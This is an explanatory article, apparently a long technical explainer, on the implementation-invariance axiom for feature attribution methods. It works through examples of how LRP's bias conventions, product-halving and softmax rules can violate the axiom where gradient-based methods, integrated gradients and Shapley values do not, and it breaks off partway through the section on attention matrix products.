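# Implementation invariance in feature attribution, and how product and softmax propagation rules violate it

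## What implementation invariance asks of a feature attribution

A feature attribution method explains a single output of a machine-learning model by giving each feature of the input (a pixel, a word, a column in a table) a score for how much it contributed to that output. Researchers have proposed dozens of such methods, which often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) reports that Krishna and colleagues compared six of them on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. One response is to write down properties, called axioms, that any acceptable method should have. The axiom of implementation invariance requires that two networks which compute the same function receive the same attributions, however different they are inside.

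The function f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = x₁·x₂·x₃ returns 24 at the input (2, 3, 4). One program computes this as (2·3)·4 = 6·4, and another as 2·(3·4) = 2·12. The two programs agree on every input, apart from rounding, so implementation invariance requires x₁ to get the same credit from both. One recent version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that passes the output score backwards through the network one operation at a time, violates this requirement. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) works through this example and gets a score for x₁ of 6 in the first program and 12 in the second.

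### The axiom and the reasons for it

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced the axiom in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. They treat a network as a function F that turns n input numbers into one output number. An attribution at an input x is a list of n numbers, a₁ to aₙ, where aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to F(x) relative to a baseline x′. The baseline is a second input that represents the absence of signal, such as a black image for an object recogniser or a vector of zeros for a text model. They use a baseline because people who blame an outcome on a cause implicitly compare the outcome with what would have happened without the cause. The axiom also applies to attribution methods that have no baseline.

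Two networks are functionally equivalent if their outputs are equal for all inputs. A method satisfies implementation invariance if it always gives identical attributions to functionally equivalent networks.

Equivalent networks can look quite unlike each other. Sundararajan and colleagues give a pair built from ReLU, the common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU( ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂) )

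g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU( ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂) )

When x₁ is at least 1, the expression inside the outer brackets is x₁ − 1 − ReLU(x₂) in both networks. When x₁ is below 1, that expression is zero or negative in both, so the outer ReLU returns 0. The two networks therefore give the same output for every input, although their inner layers compute different quantities. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) creates an equivalent network deliberately, by adding a layer in front of an image classifier's classification layers. The added layer has two new neurons whose contributions cancel in the next layer, so the classifier's outputs don't change.

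Sundararajan and colleagues give two reasons for the axiom. First, to attribute, in the everyday sense, is to assign credit or blame for an output to the input features, and that definition doesn't depend on how the network computes the output from them. The second, more practical reason is that a network often has more parameters than it needs to represent a function. Several parameter settings then give the same function, and training can end at any of them depending on the random starting point. For example, suppose we double a ReLU neuron's bias and all the weights leading into it, and halve all the weights leading out. This leaves the function unchanged, so if the attributions change, the cause is a difference that doesn't affect any of the network's predictions. *Explaining Explanations* (2020), which extends the axiom to scores for pairs of features, makes a similar argument that without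 the axiom, the scores may carry information about unimportant aspects of the model's structure rather than about its decision surface.

This argument depends largely on which aspects of a network count as "unimportant". Sundararajan and colleagues say they aim to understand a network's input-output behaviour, and the axiom is hard to reject given that aim. But someone who wants to know how a particular network works inside might well count its structure as part of the answer.

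### Equality on all inputs

Two networks are functionally equivalent only if their outputs are equal on every possible input, not just on those in a test set. Suppose a dataset records the same temperature twice, so that x₁ = x₂ in every row. If one network returns x₁ and another returns x₂, they agree on every row. But at the input (1, 0) the first returns 1 and the second returns 0, so they are not functionally equivalent. The axiom therefore lets their attributions differ, and they should differ, because the first network ignores x₂ and the second ignores x₁.

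Establishing a violation therefore requires showing that two models compute the same function, as the algebra does for the two orders of multiplication. It is not enough to find two trained models whose explanations disagree, even if they have the same accuracy or make the same predictions on all available data.

Behaviour away from the data also matters because most attribution methods evaluate the model at artificial inputs, where some features keep their real values and others take the baseline's. In Sarpong and Commey's example, x₁ = x₂ throughout the data, so the mixed inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), which several methods require, never occur. Two models that agree on all real data can disagree at those points, and their attributions can then differ without any fault in the method.

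### Four methods that satisfy the axiom

Leave-one-out (LOO) is the most direct of the methods to which researchers compare LRP. It removes one feature and records the change in the output:

LOOᵢ = f(x) − f(x without feature i)

For the product, removing a feature means setting it to zero. Any zero factor makes the product zero, so each of the three inputs gets an attribution of 24 − 0 = 24.

Gradient × Input multiplies each feature's value by the derivative of the output with respect to that feature:

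GIᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

At (2, 3, 4), the derivative with respect to x₁ is x₂·x₃ = 12, and multiplying it by x₁ gives 2·12 = 24. The derivatives with respect to x₂ and x₃ are 8 and 6, and 3·8 = 4·6 = 24. These values match LOO because the product is proportional to each factor when the other two are fixed, so the derivative times the factor's value equals the amount the product drops when that factor is set to zero.

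In both methods the three scores add up to 72, three times the output. The scores can be read as shares of the output only if they also satisfy completeness, which requires the attributions to sum to f(x) − f(x′), the output at the input minus the output at the baseline.

Integrated gradients (IG), the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, has this property. It averages the derivative along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies the average by the distance the feature has moved:

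IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ( x′ + α(x − x′) ) dα

With a baseline of zeros, the points on the line are (2α, 3α, 4α), for α from 0 to 1. The derivative with respect to x₁ at each point is 3α·4α = 12α². Its integral from 0 to 1 is 4, so the score for x₁ is 2·4 = 8. For x₂, the derivative is 8α², the integral is 8/3 and the score is 3·8/3 = 8. The same steps give x₃ a score of 4·2 = 8. The scores now sum to 24.

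Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. For a set S of features, let v(S) be the output when the features in S keep their real values and all others take the baseline's. With d features in total, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! · [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i. The weights have a plain meaning. Imagine that the features switch from baseline to real value one after another, in a random order. The Shapley value is the average change in output at the moment when feature i switches. The product stays at zero until the last factor arrives, so the whole 24 goes to whichever feature comes last. Each feature comes last in two of the six possible orders, and 24·2/6 = 8.

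All four calculations could be done without specifying the order of multiplication. LOO and Shapley values need only the outputs of f at certain inputs, and functionally equivalent networks give the same outputs at all of them. Gradient × Input and IG need derivatives, which depend only on the function. A computer finds these derivatives by applying the chain rule backwards through the network's operations, and the chain rule gives the same result for any sequence of operations that computes the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues say that the chain rule is essentially about implementation invariance.

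This reasoning assumes that the derivatives exist. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that they sometimes do not for networks with ReLU or maximum operations, and prove completeness only for functions that have a derivative at almost every point of the path. Their example is max(x₁, x₂), whose partial derivatives do not exist anywhere on the line x₁ = x₂. Software still returns numbers there, and these can depend on the implementation. The maximum can be written as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂ or as ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₁, and common deep-learning libraries take the slope of ReLU at zero to be 0. With a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), the first formula then gives IG scores of (0, 1) and the second gives (1, 0). IG is mathematically undefined in this case, so the axiom still holds wherever the method applies, but a program that computes IG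 can return scores that violate it.

### What the axiom does not settle

Many other methods satisfy implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues mention those that fit a simple surrogate model to the network's outputs near the input, without using anything inside the network. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, add SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values. These methods may give very different attributions for the same function, and the axiom provides no basis for choosing among them.

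Sundararajan and colleagues compare IG with Shapley values on the function min(x₁, x₂), at the input (1, 3) with a baseline of zeros. The output is 1. IG gives x₁ all the credit because x₁ is the smaller number along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values split the credit equally, since the output stays at zero until both features have changed from their baseline values. They concede that preferring either result is somewhat subjective. LOO gives each feature a score of 1, because removing either one takes the output to zero, while the gradient at (1, 3) is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂.

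| Method | x₁·x₂·x₃ at (2, 3, 4) | min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| LOO | 24, 24, 24 | 1, 1 |
| Gradient × Input | 24, 24, 24 | 1, 0 |
| IG, zero baseline | 8, 8, 8 | 1, 0 |
| Shapley values, zero baseline | 8, 8, 8 | ½, ½ |

IG and Shapley values agree on the product only because each factor occurs once. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that, for a product of powers with a zero baseline, IG divides the output in proportion to the exponents, whereas the Shapley value divides it equally among the features present. For x₁¹⁰⁰·x₂, x₁ gets 100/101 of the output under IG and half under the Shapley value.

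The scores from a single method can depend on the choice of baseline. For x₁·x₂ at (1, 1), Sarpong and Commey calculate IG scores of (½, ½) from the baseline (0, 0) and (0, 1) from the baseline (1, 0). The function and the prediction are the same in both cases, but the user has asked for a different comparison.

A method can satisfy the axiom and still be plainly wrong. A method that gives every feature a score of zero for every network is invariant. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) defines, for another purpose, a method for models with one input that returns F(x′) − F(x). It depends only on the function, and it has the wrong sign whenever the output changes. Gradient × Input, which is used in practice, fails on f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2. The output rises from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input,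 but the function is flat from x = 1 onwards, so the gradient at the input is zero and the only feature gets a score of zero. Sundararajan and colleagues use this function to argue for a separate axiom, sensitivity, which requires that if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a nonzero score. LRP does better than plain gradients here, which is part of the reason people use it even though it depends on the implementation.

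Implementation invariance is most useful for ruling out methods whose scores depend on something besides the function. Satisfying it gives little evidence that a method's scores are good.

### The uniqueness theorem and its repair

Sundararajan and colleagues hoped to get more out of the axioms by combining them. Besides implementation invariance and completeness they used two others. Dummy, which they call sensitivity(b), requires a score of zero for any feature on which the function does not depend. Linearity requires that, if a model is a weighted sum of two models, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. They then claimed that the only methods with all four properties are path methods, which generalise IG by replacing the straight line with some other curve γ from baseline to input:

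aᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ( γ(α) ) · dγᵢ/dα dα

The proof relies on a 2004 theorem by the economist Eric Friedman about dividing the cost of a project among participants with different demands. Lundstrom and colleagues concluded that the theorem does not carry over to neural networks. In Friedman's setting, the cost never falls when a participant demands more, and nobody's share is negative. A network's output can fall as a feature increases, which makes negative attributions unavoidable. Friedman's theorem also covers only monotone paths, along which no feature reverses direction.

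Their counterexample uses F = x₁·x₂ with the baseline (0, 0), the input (1, 0), and a path that runs from (0, 0) to (0, 1), then to (1, 1), then to (1, 0). The first leg adds nothing to either score, because x₁ is zero. On the second leg x₁ rises while x₂ is 1, so x₁ gets a score of 1. On the last leg x₂ falls while x₁ is 1, so x₂ gets a score of −1. The scores sum to zero, as completeness requires, and the method also satisfies the other three axioms. But on this function no monotone path, or average over monotone paths, can produce a negative score. The theorem as first claimed, with "path methods" in Friedman's sense, is therefore false. Lundstrom and colleagues leave open whether it becomes true once non-monotone paths and averages over them are allowed.

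They do repair the original version by adding one more axiom, non-decreasing positivity. It requires that no feature get a negative score if the output never falls as features move from baseline to input. With this axiom, the methods that satisfy completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly the averages over monotone path methods. The proof covers smooth functions and extends to ReLU networks if the paths spend almost no time on the kinks. Shapley values belong to this family because they average over one path for each order of the features.

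The repaired list omits implementation invariance because Lundstrom and colleagues already build it into their definition of an attribution method, which takes an input, a baseline and a function. This definition excludes methods that depend on the network's internal structure, as LRP generally does. The theorem therefore describes the options open to someone who already accepts implementation invariance, and gives no independent argument for accepting it.

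The claim that IG is special among path methods needed a similar correction. Sundararajan and colleagues had argued that only the straight-line path preserves symmetry, meaning that two interchangeable features with equal values and equal baselines always get equal scores. Lerma and Lucas constructed a path that is straight when the two features meet this condition and curved otherwise. Their path also preserves symmetry, because the requirement does not apply where the path curves. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn restore the result by adding affine scale invariance, which requires scores to stay the same when a feature's units change, say from Fahrenheit to Celsius, and the model is adjusted to match. IG is then the only monotone path method with both properties. They also give other sets of axioms that only IG satisfies, but still think it unlikely that there is one best attribution method. Cost-sharing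 theory already has a proof that no method can satisfy every desirable property. So the fact that LRP violates implementation invariance does not by itself make IG the right replacement.

### Attention

The disputed LRP rules concern the attention layers of transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector. An attention layer lets information pass from one token to another. It multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices, and so produces a query, a key and a value for that token. The query of one token and the key of another determine how much the first draws on the second, and the value is the content that it draws. Stacked row by row, these vectors form the matrices Q, K and V, and the layer computes

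Z = QKᵀ / √d

A = softmax(Z)

O = AV

where d is the length of a query or key vector. The entry Zⱼᵢ is a score for how well the query of token j matches the key of token i. Softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to 1, by taking the exponential of every score and dividing by the total for the row. The output for token j is then the average of all the value vectors with those weights. If a token has scores of 0 and ln 3 for two tokens whose values are the single numbers 8 and 4, the exponentials are 1 and 3, the weights are ¼ and ¾, and the output is 2 + 3 = 5.

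A network with attention layers has many functionally equivalent versions. Doubling the matrix that produces the queries and halving the one that produces the keys leaves Z unchanged. Both scalings give the same outputs, so a training loss computed from the outputs is the same for both.

The equations also contain two products of quantities that both depend on the input, QKᵀ and AV. In ordinary attention, the softmax is applied between them, so QKᵀ must be computed first. Linear attention omits the softmax, and You and colleagues note that the layer can then compute QKᵀV as either (QKᵀ)V or Q(KᵀV). Both orders give the same output, but the second avoids building a table with an entry for every pair of tokens, which saves a lot of computation on long texts. For a single token whose query, key and value are single numbers, both expressions reduce to q·k·v, a product of three factors like the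 one at (2, 3, 4).

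## Why passing relevance back layer by layer can depend on the implementation

Leave-one-out, Gradient × Input, integrated gradients and Shapley values use only a network's outputs or derivatives, so functionally equivalent networks get the same scores. LRP, which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, also uses the values of the neurons between the input and the output. Those values can differ between equivalent networks, just as (2·3)·4 has the intermediate result 6 and 2·(3·4) has 12. Whether LRP's scores then differ depends on the rule it applies at each operation, since calculating a gradient also involves the intermediate neurons and still gives the same answer for both networks.

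### From the output score to the inputs

LRP first runs the network forwards and stores the value of every neuron. It then gives the output neuron a relevance equal to its value. In a classifier, this is the score of the class being explained, and the other classes start with a relevance of zero. LRP then works backwards, using a local rule at each operation to divide the relevance of the operation's result among its inputs. If a neuron feeds several others, its relevance is the sum of what it receives from each of them. The attribution of an input feature is the total relevance it receives.

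Most of the operations in a network are linear layers, in which each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant called the bias:

zⱼ = Σᵢ xᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ

The usual rule for these layers is the ε-rule:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ xᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε·sign(zⱼ)) · Rⱼ

Each input gets a share of Rⱼ in proportion to xᵢwᵢⱼ, its contribution to zⱼ. The small positive number ε prevents division by zero.

Consider a network with two inputs, two ReLU neurons and no biases:

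a₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

a₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

y = a₁ + 2a₂

At (2, 1), a₁ is 3, a₂ is 1 and y is 5. With ε set to zero, the output's relevance of 5 splits into 3 for a₁ and 2 for a₂. The inputs x₁ and x₂ contributed 2 and 1 to a₁, so they get 2 and 1 of its relevance. Their contributions to a₂ are 2 and −1, which sum to 1, so a₂'s relevance of 2 splits into 4 and −2. In total, x₁ gets 2 + 4 = 6 and x₂ gets 1 − 2 = −1. The negative score means x₂ lowered the output.

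The relevance sums to 5 at the output, at the hidden neurons and at the inputs, a property called conservation. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) expresses it with matrices. Each column of a layer's matrix holds the shares into which one neuron's relevance is split, and the method conserves relevance if every column sums to 1. Conservation lets a user read the scores as parts of the output, but it fixes only their total. The two programs for x₁·x₂·x₃ both distribute 24 but give x₁ different scores.

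### Biases, activations and normalisation

A bias contributes to a neuron's value but isn't an input feature, so it's unclear where its share of the relevance should go. Suppose z = x + 1 at x = 3, and z has a relevance of 4. If the bias keeps its share of 1, x gets 3. If the calculation leaves the bias out of the denominator, x gets 3/3 of the relevance, which is 4.

Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, let the bias absorb its share of the relevance. Their method is the version of LRP that gives x₁ a score of 6 or 12 depending on the order of multiplication. They point out that Bach and colleagues treated a bias as an extra neuron with a constant value of 1, so its relevance still counts towards the total even though it never reaches the inputs. They also mention that excluding the bias, or dividing its share equally among the inputs, would instead enforce conservation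 among the inputs alone. Published versions of the ε-rule differ on whether the denominator includes the bias. You and colleagues leave it out, whereas Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, include it.

Activation functions such as ReLU turn one number into another. Since there is only one input, AttnLRP's identity rule passes all the relevance back to it.

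For other operations Achtibat and colleagues derive rules from Deep Taylor Decomposition, a framework that Montavon and colleagues published in 2017. It replaces an operation f with a linear approximation around a reference point x̃:

f(x) ≈ f(x̃) + Σᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x̃) · (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)

The terms that contain xᵢ are the contributions of the inputs, and the constant terms and approximation error act as a bias. Multiplying each contribution by R/f(x) turns it into a share of the relevance R. For a linear layer, the approximation is exact at every reference point, and the result is the ε-rule. For a nonlinear operation, the result depends on which reference point the designer picks and how they treat the bias.

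Normalisation layers, which rescale a vector to a standard size, show how much this choice can matter. RMSNorm, a common type, divides each entry by the square root of the mean of the squared entries. For the vector (1, 7) the divisor is 5, so the second output is 7/5 = 1.4. If the reference point is the actual input, the two entries contribute −0.028 and 0.028 to this output, and all of the relevance goes to the bias. The contributions cancel because doubling the whole vector leaves the output unchanged. Ali and colleagues, whose 2022 variant of LRP for transformers preceded AttnLRP, found nearly the same problem in LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean. They proposed treating the divisor as a constant, which assigns all 1.4 to the entry 7. Achtibat and colleagues show that Deep Taylor Decomposition also gives this identity rule if the reference point is zero and there is no bias term.

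### When LRP follows the chain rule

LRP is easier to compare with gradients if we divide each node's relevance by its activation (its value in the forward pass) to get the node's multiplier. In the example above, the multipliers are 5/5 = 1 for the output, 3/3 = 1 for a₁, 2/1 = 2 for a₂, 6/2 = 3 for x₁ and −1/1 = −1 for x₂. Near (2, 1) both ReLU neurons are active, so the network computes (x₁ + x₂) + 2(x₁ − x₂) = 3x₁ − x₂, whose derivatives are also 3 and −1.

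This match holds for linear layers in general. Let ε tend to zero, let the bias absorb its share, and divide the ε-rule by xᵢ:

mᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · Rⱼ/zⱼ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · mⱼ

The chain rule uses the same formula to pass a derivative back through a linear layer, and both calculations start from 1 at the output. The denominator has to include the bias, because Rⱼ/zⱼ is the neuron's multiplier only if zⱼ is the neuron's full value.

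For an activation function a = σ(z), the identity rule leaves the relevance unchanged, so the multiplier changes by the ratio of the two values:

m(z) = m(a) · σ(z)/z

The chain rule uses the derivative σ′(z) instead of σ(z)/z. For ReLU, both are 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative. Ancona and colleagues use this to prove, working back from the output one layer at a time, that LRP with the ε-rule gives the same scores as Gradient × Input in networks whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs. They credit earlier proofs to Shrikumar and colleagues and to Kindermans and colleagues, both from 2016. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) recommends computing the ε-rule for linear layers through Gradient × Input, which needs no ε because it involves no division.

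Gradient × Input satisfies implementation invariance, so this form of LRP also satisfies it on ReLU networks, wherever the derivatives exist. More generally, if the multipliers follow the chain rule at every operation, the scores at the inputs depend only on the function. A violation therefore requires at least one operation where the propagation rule departs from the chain rule, but such a departure doesn't always cause a violation. For example, in a chain of activation functions with one input each, the ratios cancel, and the result depends only on the first and last values.

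Even the stabiliser ε makes relevance depend slightly on the implementation. Suppose we again double a ReLU neuron's bias and incoming weights and halve its outgoing weights. With ε = 0.1, a neuron whose value is 1 before the change passes on 1/1.1, or 91%, of its relevance. After the change, its value is 2 and it passes on 2/2.1, or 95%. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) uses ε = 0.1 at every layer of a ReLU network for the Lorenz-63 system, a standard three-variable model of chaos. The scores resemble those of Gradient × Input but are smoother, because the large ε damps relevance at neurons with small values. A much smaller ε would make this effect negligible except where a neuron's value is close to zero.

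Smooth activation functions cause larger departures from the chain rule. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), is about 0.5 at z = 0.01, so the identity rule multiplies by about 50 where the chain rule multiplies by 0.25. In Ancona and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, LRP failed to produce meaningful scores for networks with sigmoid activations, and they suspect that these very large ratios concentrated the relevance on a few pixels. The gap is much smaller for GELU, which is common in transformers. At z = 1, the identity rule multiplies by 0.84 and the chain rule by 1.08.

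A violation is easy to derive from the sigmoid. For every x,

sigmoid(x) = ½ + ½·tanh(x/2)

At x = ln 3, both sides equal 0.75. If a network computes the left side with a sigmoid neuron, the identity rule gives x a score of 0.75. If an equivalent network computes the right side with a tanh neuron and a linear layer, the bias of ½ absorbs 0.5 and x gets only 0.25. Leaving the bias out of the denominator would give x a score of 0.75 in both networks. But in ReLU networks, that convention breaks implementation invariance, while letting the bias absorb its share does not.

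### Discrete gradients and DeepLIFT

Sundararajan and colleagues explain the violations differently. They say that LRP and a related method, DeepLIFT, replace ordinary gradients with discrete gradients. A discrete gradient is the change in a quantity over a large step, divided by the size of the step. The chain rule doesn't hold in general for discrete gradients, so multiplying them layer by layer can give a result that depends on the network's intermediate computations.

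DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues developed, runs the network on both the input and a baseline. Its main version, the Rescale rule, multiplies at each activation function by

(σ(z) − σ(z̄)) / (z − z̄)

where z̄ is the neuron's value for the baseline. LRP's factor σ(z)/z is also a discrete gradient, measured from zero, if σ(0) = 0. This is true of ReLU and tanh but not of the sigmoid. For ReLU, the slope is constant between zero and z, so the discrete gradient equals the ordinary one. Ancona and colleagues show that LRP and DeepLIFT coincide for a baseline of zeros if the network has no biases and all its activation functions satisfy σ(0) = 0.

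The chain rule can fail for discrete gradients when several quantities feed one operation. A discrete gradient gives the operation one average slope for their combined change and uses this slope for all of them, even if they changed at different points between baseline and input. Sundararajan and colleagues state the failure without this condition. They write that Δf/Δg is not equal to (Δf/Δh)·(Δh/Δg), where f depends on h, h depends on g, and Δ is the change from baseline to input. However, if each symbol is a single number and Δh isn't zero, Δh cancels and the two sides are equal.

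Discrete gradients do have an advantage for functions such as f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where Gradient × Input gives x a score of zero at x = 2 because the function is flat there. With a baseline of 0, the value inside the ReLU goes from 1 to −1 and the ReLU's output goes from 1 to 0. DeepLIFT therefore uses a slope of ½, and x gets the full score of 1. Sundararajan and colleagues credit LRP with the same advantage, but the ε-rule lacks it when the bias absorbs its share of the relevance. At x = 2 the ReLU returns 0, so the output comes entirely from the bias and x gets a score of zero. In ReLU networks, this form of LRP has the gradient's implementation invariance, but it also gives inputs a score of zero where the function is flat.

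### The ReLU counterexample

To show that LRP and DeepLIFT violate the axiom, Sundararajan and colleagues use their two equivalent ReLU networks at the input (3, 1):

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU( ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂) )

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU( ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂) )

The outer ReLU receives 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 in f and 2 − 1 = 1 in g, so both networks return 1. The identity rule passes this relevance of 1 to the sum inside the outer ReLU.

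If we first leave the biases out of the denominators, the contributions in f are 3 and −1, which sum to 2, so x₁ gets 3/2 = 1.5 and x₂ gets −1/2 = −0.5. In g, the contributions are 2 and −1, which sum to 1, so the two inner neurons get 2 and −1. The first neuron computes ReLU(x₁ − 1), whose only input is x₁, so x₁ gets the whole 2. The scores are (1.5, −0.5) for f and (2, −1) for g, which violates the axiom.

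If the biases absorb their share of the relevance, both networks give (3, −1). In f, the full sum is 1, so x₁ gets 3/1 = 3, x₂ gets −1 and the bias gets −1. In g, the inner neurons again get 2 and −1. The first neuron computes x₁ − 1 = 2, so its relevance of 2 divides into 3 for x₁ and −1 for the bias. The derivatives of the shared function at this point are 1 and −1, so Gradient × Input also gives (3, −1), as the equivalence proof requires.

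The same arithmetic gives the scores for the other conventions and methods:

| Method | Scores for f | Scores for g |
|---|---|---|
| ε-rule, bias absorbs its share | 3, −1 | 3, −1 |
| ε-rule, bias left out of the denominator | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |
| ε-rule, bias's share divided equally among inputs | 2.5, −1.5 | 2, −1 |
| DeepLIFT, zero baseline | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |
| IG, zero baseline | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |

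Sundararajan et al. report that LRP gives different scores for the two networks, but the ε-rule can't produce this result when biases absorb relevance. You et al. cite the example as evidence that LRP in general violates implementation invariance, but for the ε-rule, the example shows this only under some treatments of the bias.

Under the convention that satisfies the axiom, the input scores sum to 2 although the output is 1, because it assigns the remaining −1 to the bias. The other two conventions make the input scores alone sum to the output, but both give different scores for f and g.

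A bias is the same for the baseline and the input, so it drops out of every difference, and DeepLIFT's violation doesn't depend on how biases are treated. In f, the value entering the outer ReLU goes from −1 to 1. Half of that change happens where the ReLU is inactive, so DeepLIFT halves the credit of both features. In g, the value entering the outer ReLU goes from 0 to 1, where the slope is 1, so DeepLIFT reduces only the credit of x₁, which it multiplies by 2/3 at the inner ReLU. IG averages the derivative of the whole function along a path that is the same for both networks.

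### Neurons that cancel

Some LRP rules depart from the chain rule even at linear layers. The z⁺-rule divides relevance only among the inputs with positive contributions:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ)⁺ / Σₖ(xₖwₖⱼ)⁺ · Rⱼ

where (·)⁺ replaces negative numbers with zero. This makes the scores easy to manipulate. Take a network that returns y = x₁ and ignores x₂. An equivalent network adds two neurons, p = x₂ and n = −x₂, and computes y = x₁ + p + n. At (1, 5), the contributions to y are 1, 5 and −5. The z⁺-rule ignores the −5 and divides the output's relevance of 1 into 1/6 for x₁ and 5/6 for p, which passes its share on to x₂. So x₂ gets most of the credit for an output that it can't affect. The ε-rule gives p and n relevances of 5 and −5, which cancel when they reach x₂.

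*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* adds two cancelling neurons to VGG19, an image classifier. The input is a grid of four images, and the weights connecting the classification layers for one image to the features of the other three are zero. The two neurons collect the features of these other three images with opposite signs, so the classifier's scores stay the same. But under the z⁺-rule, almost all the relevance flows through the positive neuron, and the heatmaps highlight images that have no influence on the score. The study builds this pair of neurons on purpose, so the result doesn't show how often training produces anything similar. It does show that someone who can edit a model could redirect its explanations without changing any of its predictions.

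The same study also shows why people use such a rule. It tests the γ-rule, which gives positive contributions extra weight. This rule equals the ε-rule at γ = 0 and approaches the z⁺-rule as γ grows. The test measures how much of the positive relevance falls on the image of the correct class. At the input layer, LRP did badly for γ up to 0.01 and well for higher values. According to the study, this is because the extra weight preserves the signs of the scores from the last layers, where even the ε-rule locates the correct image well. The study adds that the resulting heatmaps leave out some of what the network computes.

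AttnLRP uses the γ-rule for linear layers in vision transformers, where Achtibat and colleagues found that the ε-rule gives noisy scores, and the ε-rule in language models, where they saw no such noise. In language models, AttnLRP therefore follows the chain rule at linear layers, apart from the effect of ε. It also follows the chain rule at softmax, because its softmax rule takes the actual input as the reference point and assigns the bias its share of the relevance. It departs from the chain rule at smooth activation functions, normalisation and products. At a product, no rule can both follow the chain rule and conserve relevance. The derivative of u·v with respect to u is v, and likewise for v, so the chain rule would give each factor the product's entire relevance and double the total. AttnLRP keeps the total unchanged by giving each factor half.

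## Products: how halving relevance depends on the order of multiplication

In y = x₁ + x₂·x₃ at (6, 2, 3), x₁ and the product each add 6 to an output of 12. Gradient × Input gives all three features a score of 6, so the total of 18 counts the product twice. AttnLRP gives x₂ and x₃ a score of 3 each, so the total matches the output of 12.

### Why each factor gets half

The excess grows with the number of factors. If scaling every input by t scales the output by tᴺ, the Gradient × Input scores sum to N times the output, which is why they came to 72 for x₁·x₂·x₃ = 24. *MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) derives the two-factor case for Mamba, a sequence model that carries an internal state from one token to the next instead of using attention. Each Mamba block ends by multiplying two quantities that both depend on the block's input. When both are replaced by linear approximations,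 their product is quadratic in the input, so Gradient × Input returns twice the relevance that arrived. The paper calls this a "spurious doubling" and removes it by halving the relevance.

Achtibat and colleagues reach the same rule through Deep Taylor Decomposition, with the actual input as the reference point. Let f be the product of N factors. The contribution of each factor is its value times the derivative, which is the whole product f. The N contributions sum to N·f, so the approximation needs a bias of −(N − 1)·f to return the right value. The rule then depends on what happens to this negative bias:

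- If the bias absorbs its share of the relevance R, each factor gets R and the bias gets −(N − 1)·R. This is the chain rule.
- If the calculation omits the bias, each factor gets R·f/(N·f) = R/N.
- If the factors share the bias equally, each gets R·(f − (N − 1)·f/N)/f, which is also R/N.

Achtibat and colleagues prefer no bias for products because a product is zero when all its factors are zero. Softmax returns positive weights even when all its inputs are zero, so they let a bias absorb relevance there.

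The second derivation uses Shapley values, which divide a product equally among its factors when the baseline is zero. But relevance propagation applies this rule to one product at a time, and combining the Shapley values from each step doesn't generally give the Shapley values for the whole sequence of products.

In terms of multipliers, the rule for p = u·v is

m(u) = ½ · v · m(p)

m(v) = ½ · u · m(p)

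The chain rule has the same form as the halving rule, but without the ½. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues use this to implement the halving rule in ordinary deep-learning software with little extra work. They replace u·v with ½·u·v + ½·[u·v], where the software treats the bracketed term as a constant. The value stays the same and the derivative halves, so an ordinary Gradient × Input calculation on the modified network returns the LRP scores.

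### Matrix products in attention

An attention layer multiplies matrices, and each entry of the result is a sum of products. For O = AV, the entry for token j in dimension p is

Oⱼₚ = Σᵢ AⱼᵢVᵢₚ

AttnLRP first applies the ε-rule to the sum, which gives each term AⱼᵢVᵢₚ relevance in proportion to its size. It then splits each term's relevance equally between the attention weight and the value. Leaving out the small ε, the two steps combine into

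R(Aⱼᵢ) = Σₚ AⱼᵢVᵢₚ / (2Oⱼₚ) · R(Oⱼₚ)

R(Vᵢₚ) = Σⱼ AⱼᵢVᵢₚ / (2Oⱼₚ) · R(Oⱼₚ)

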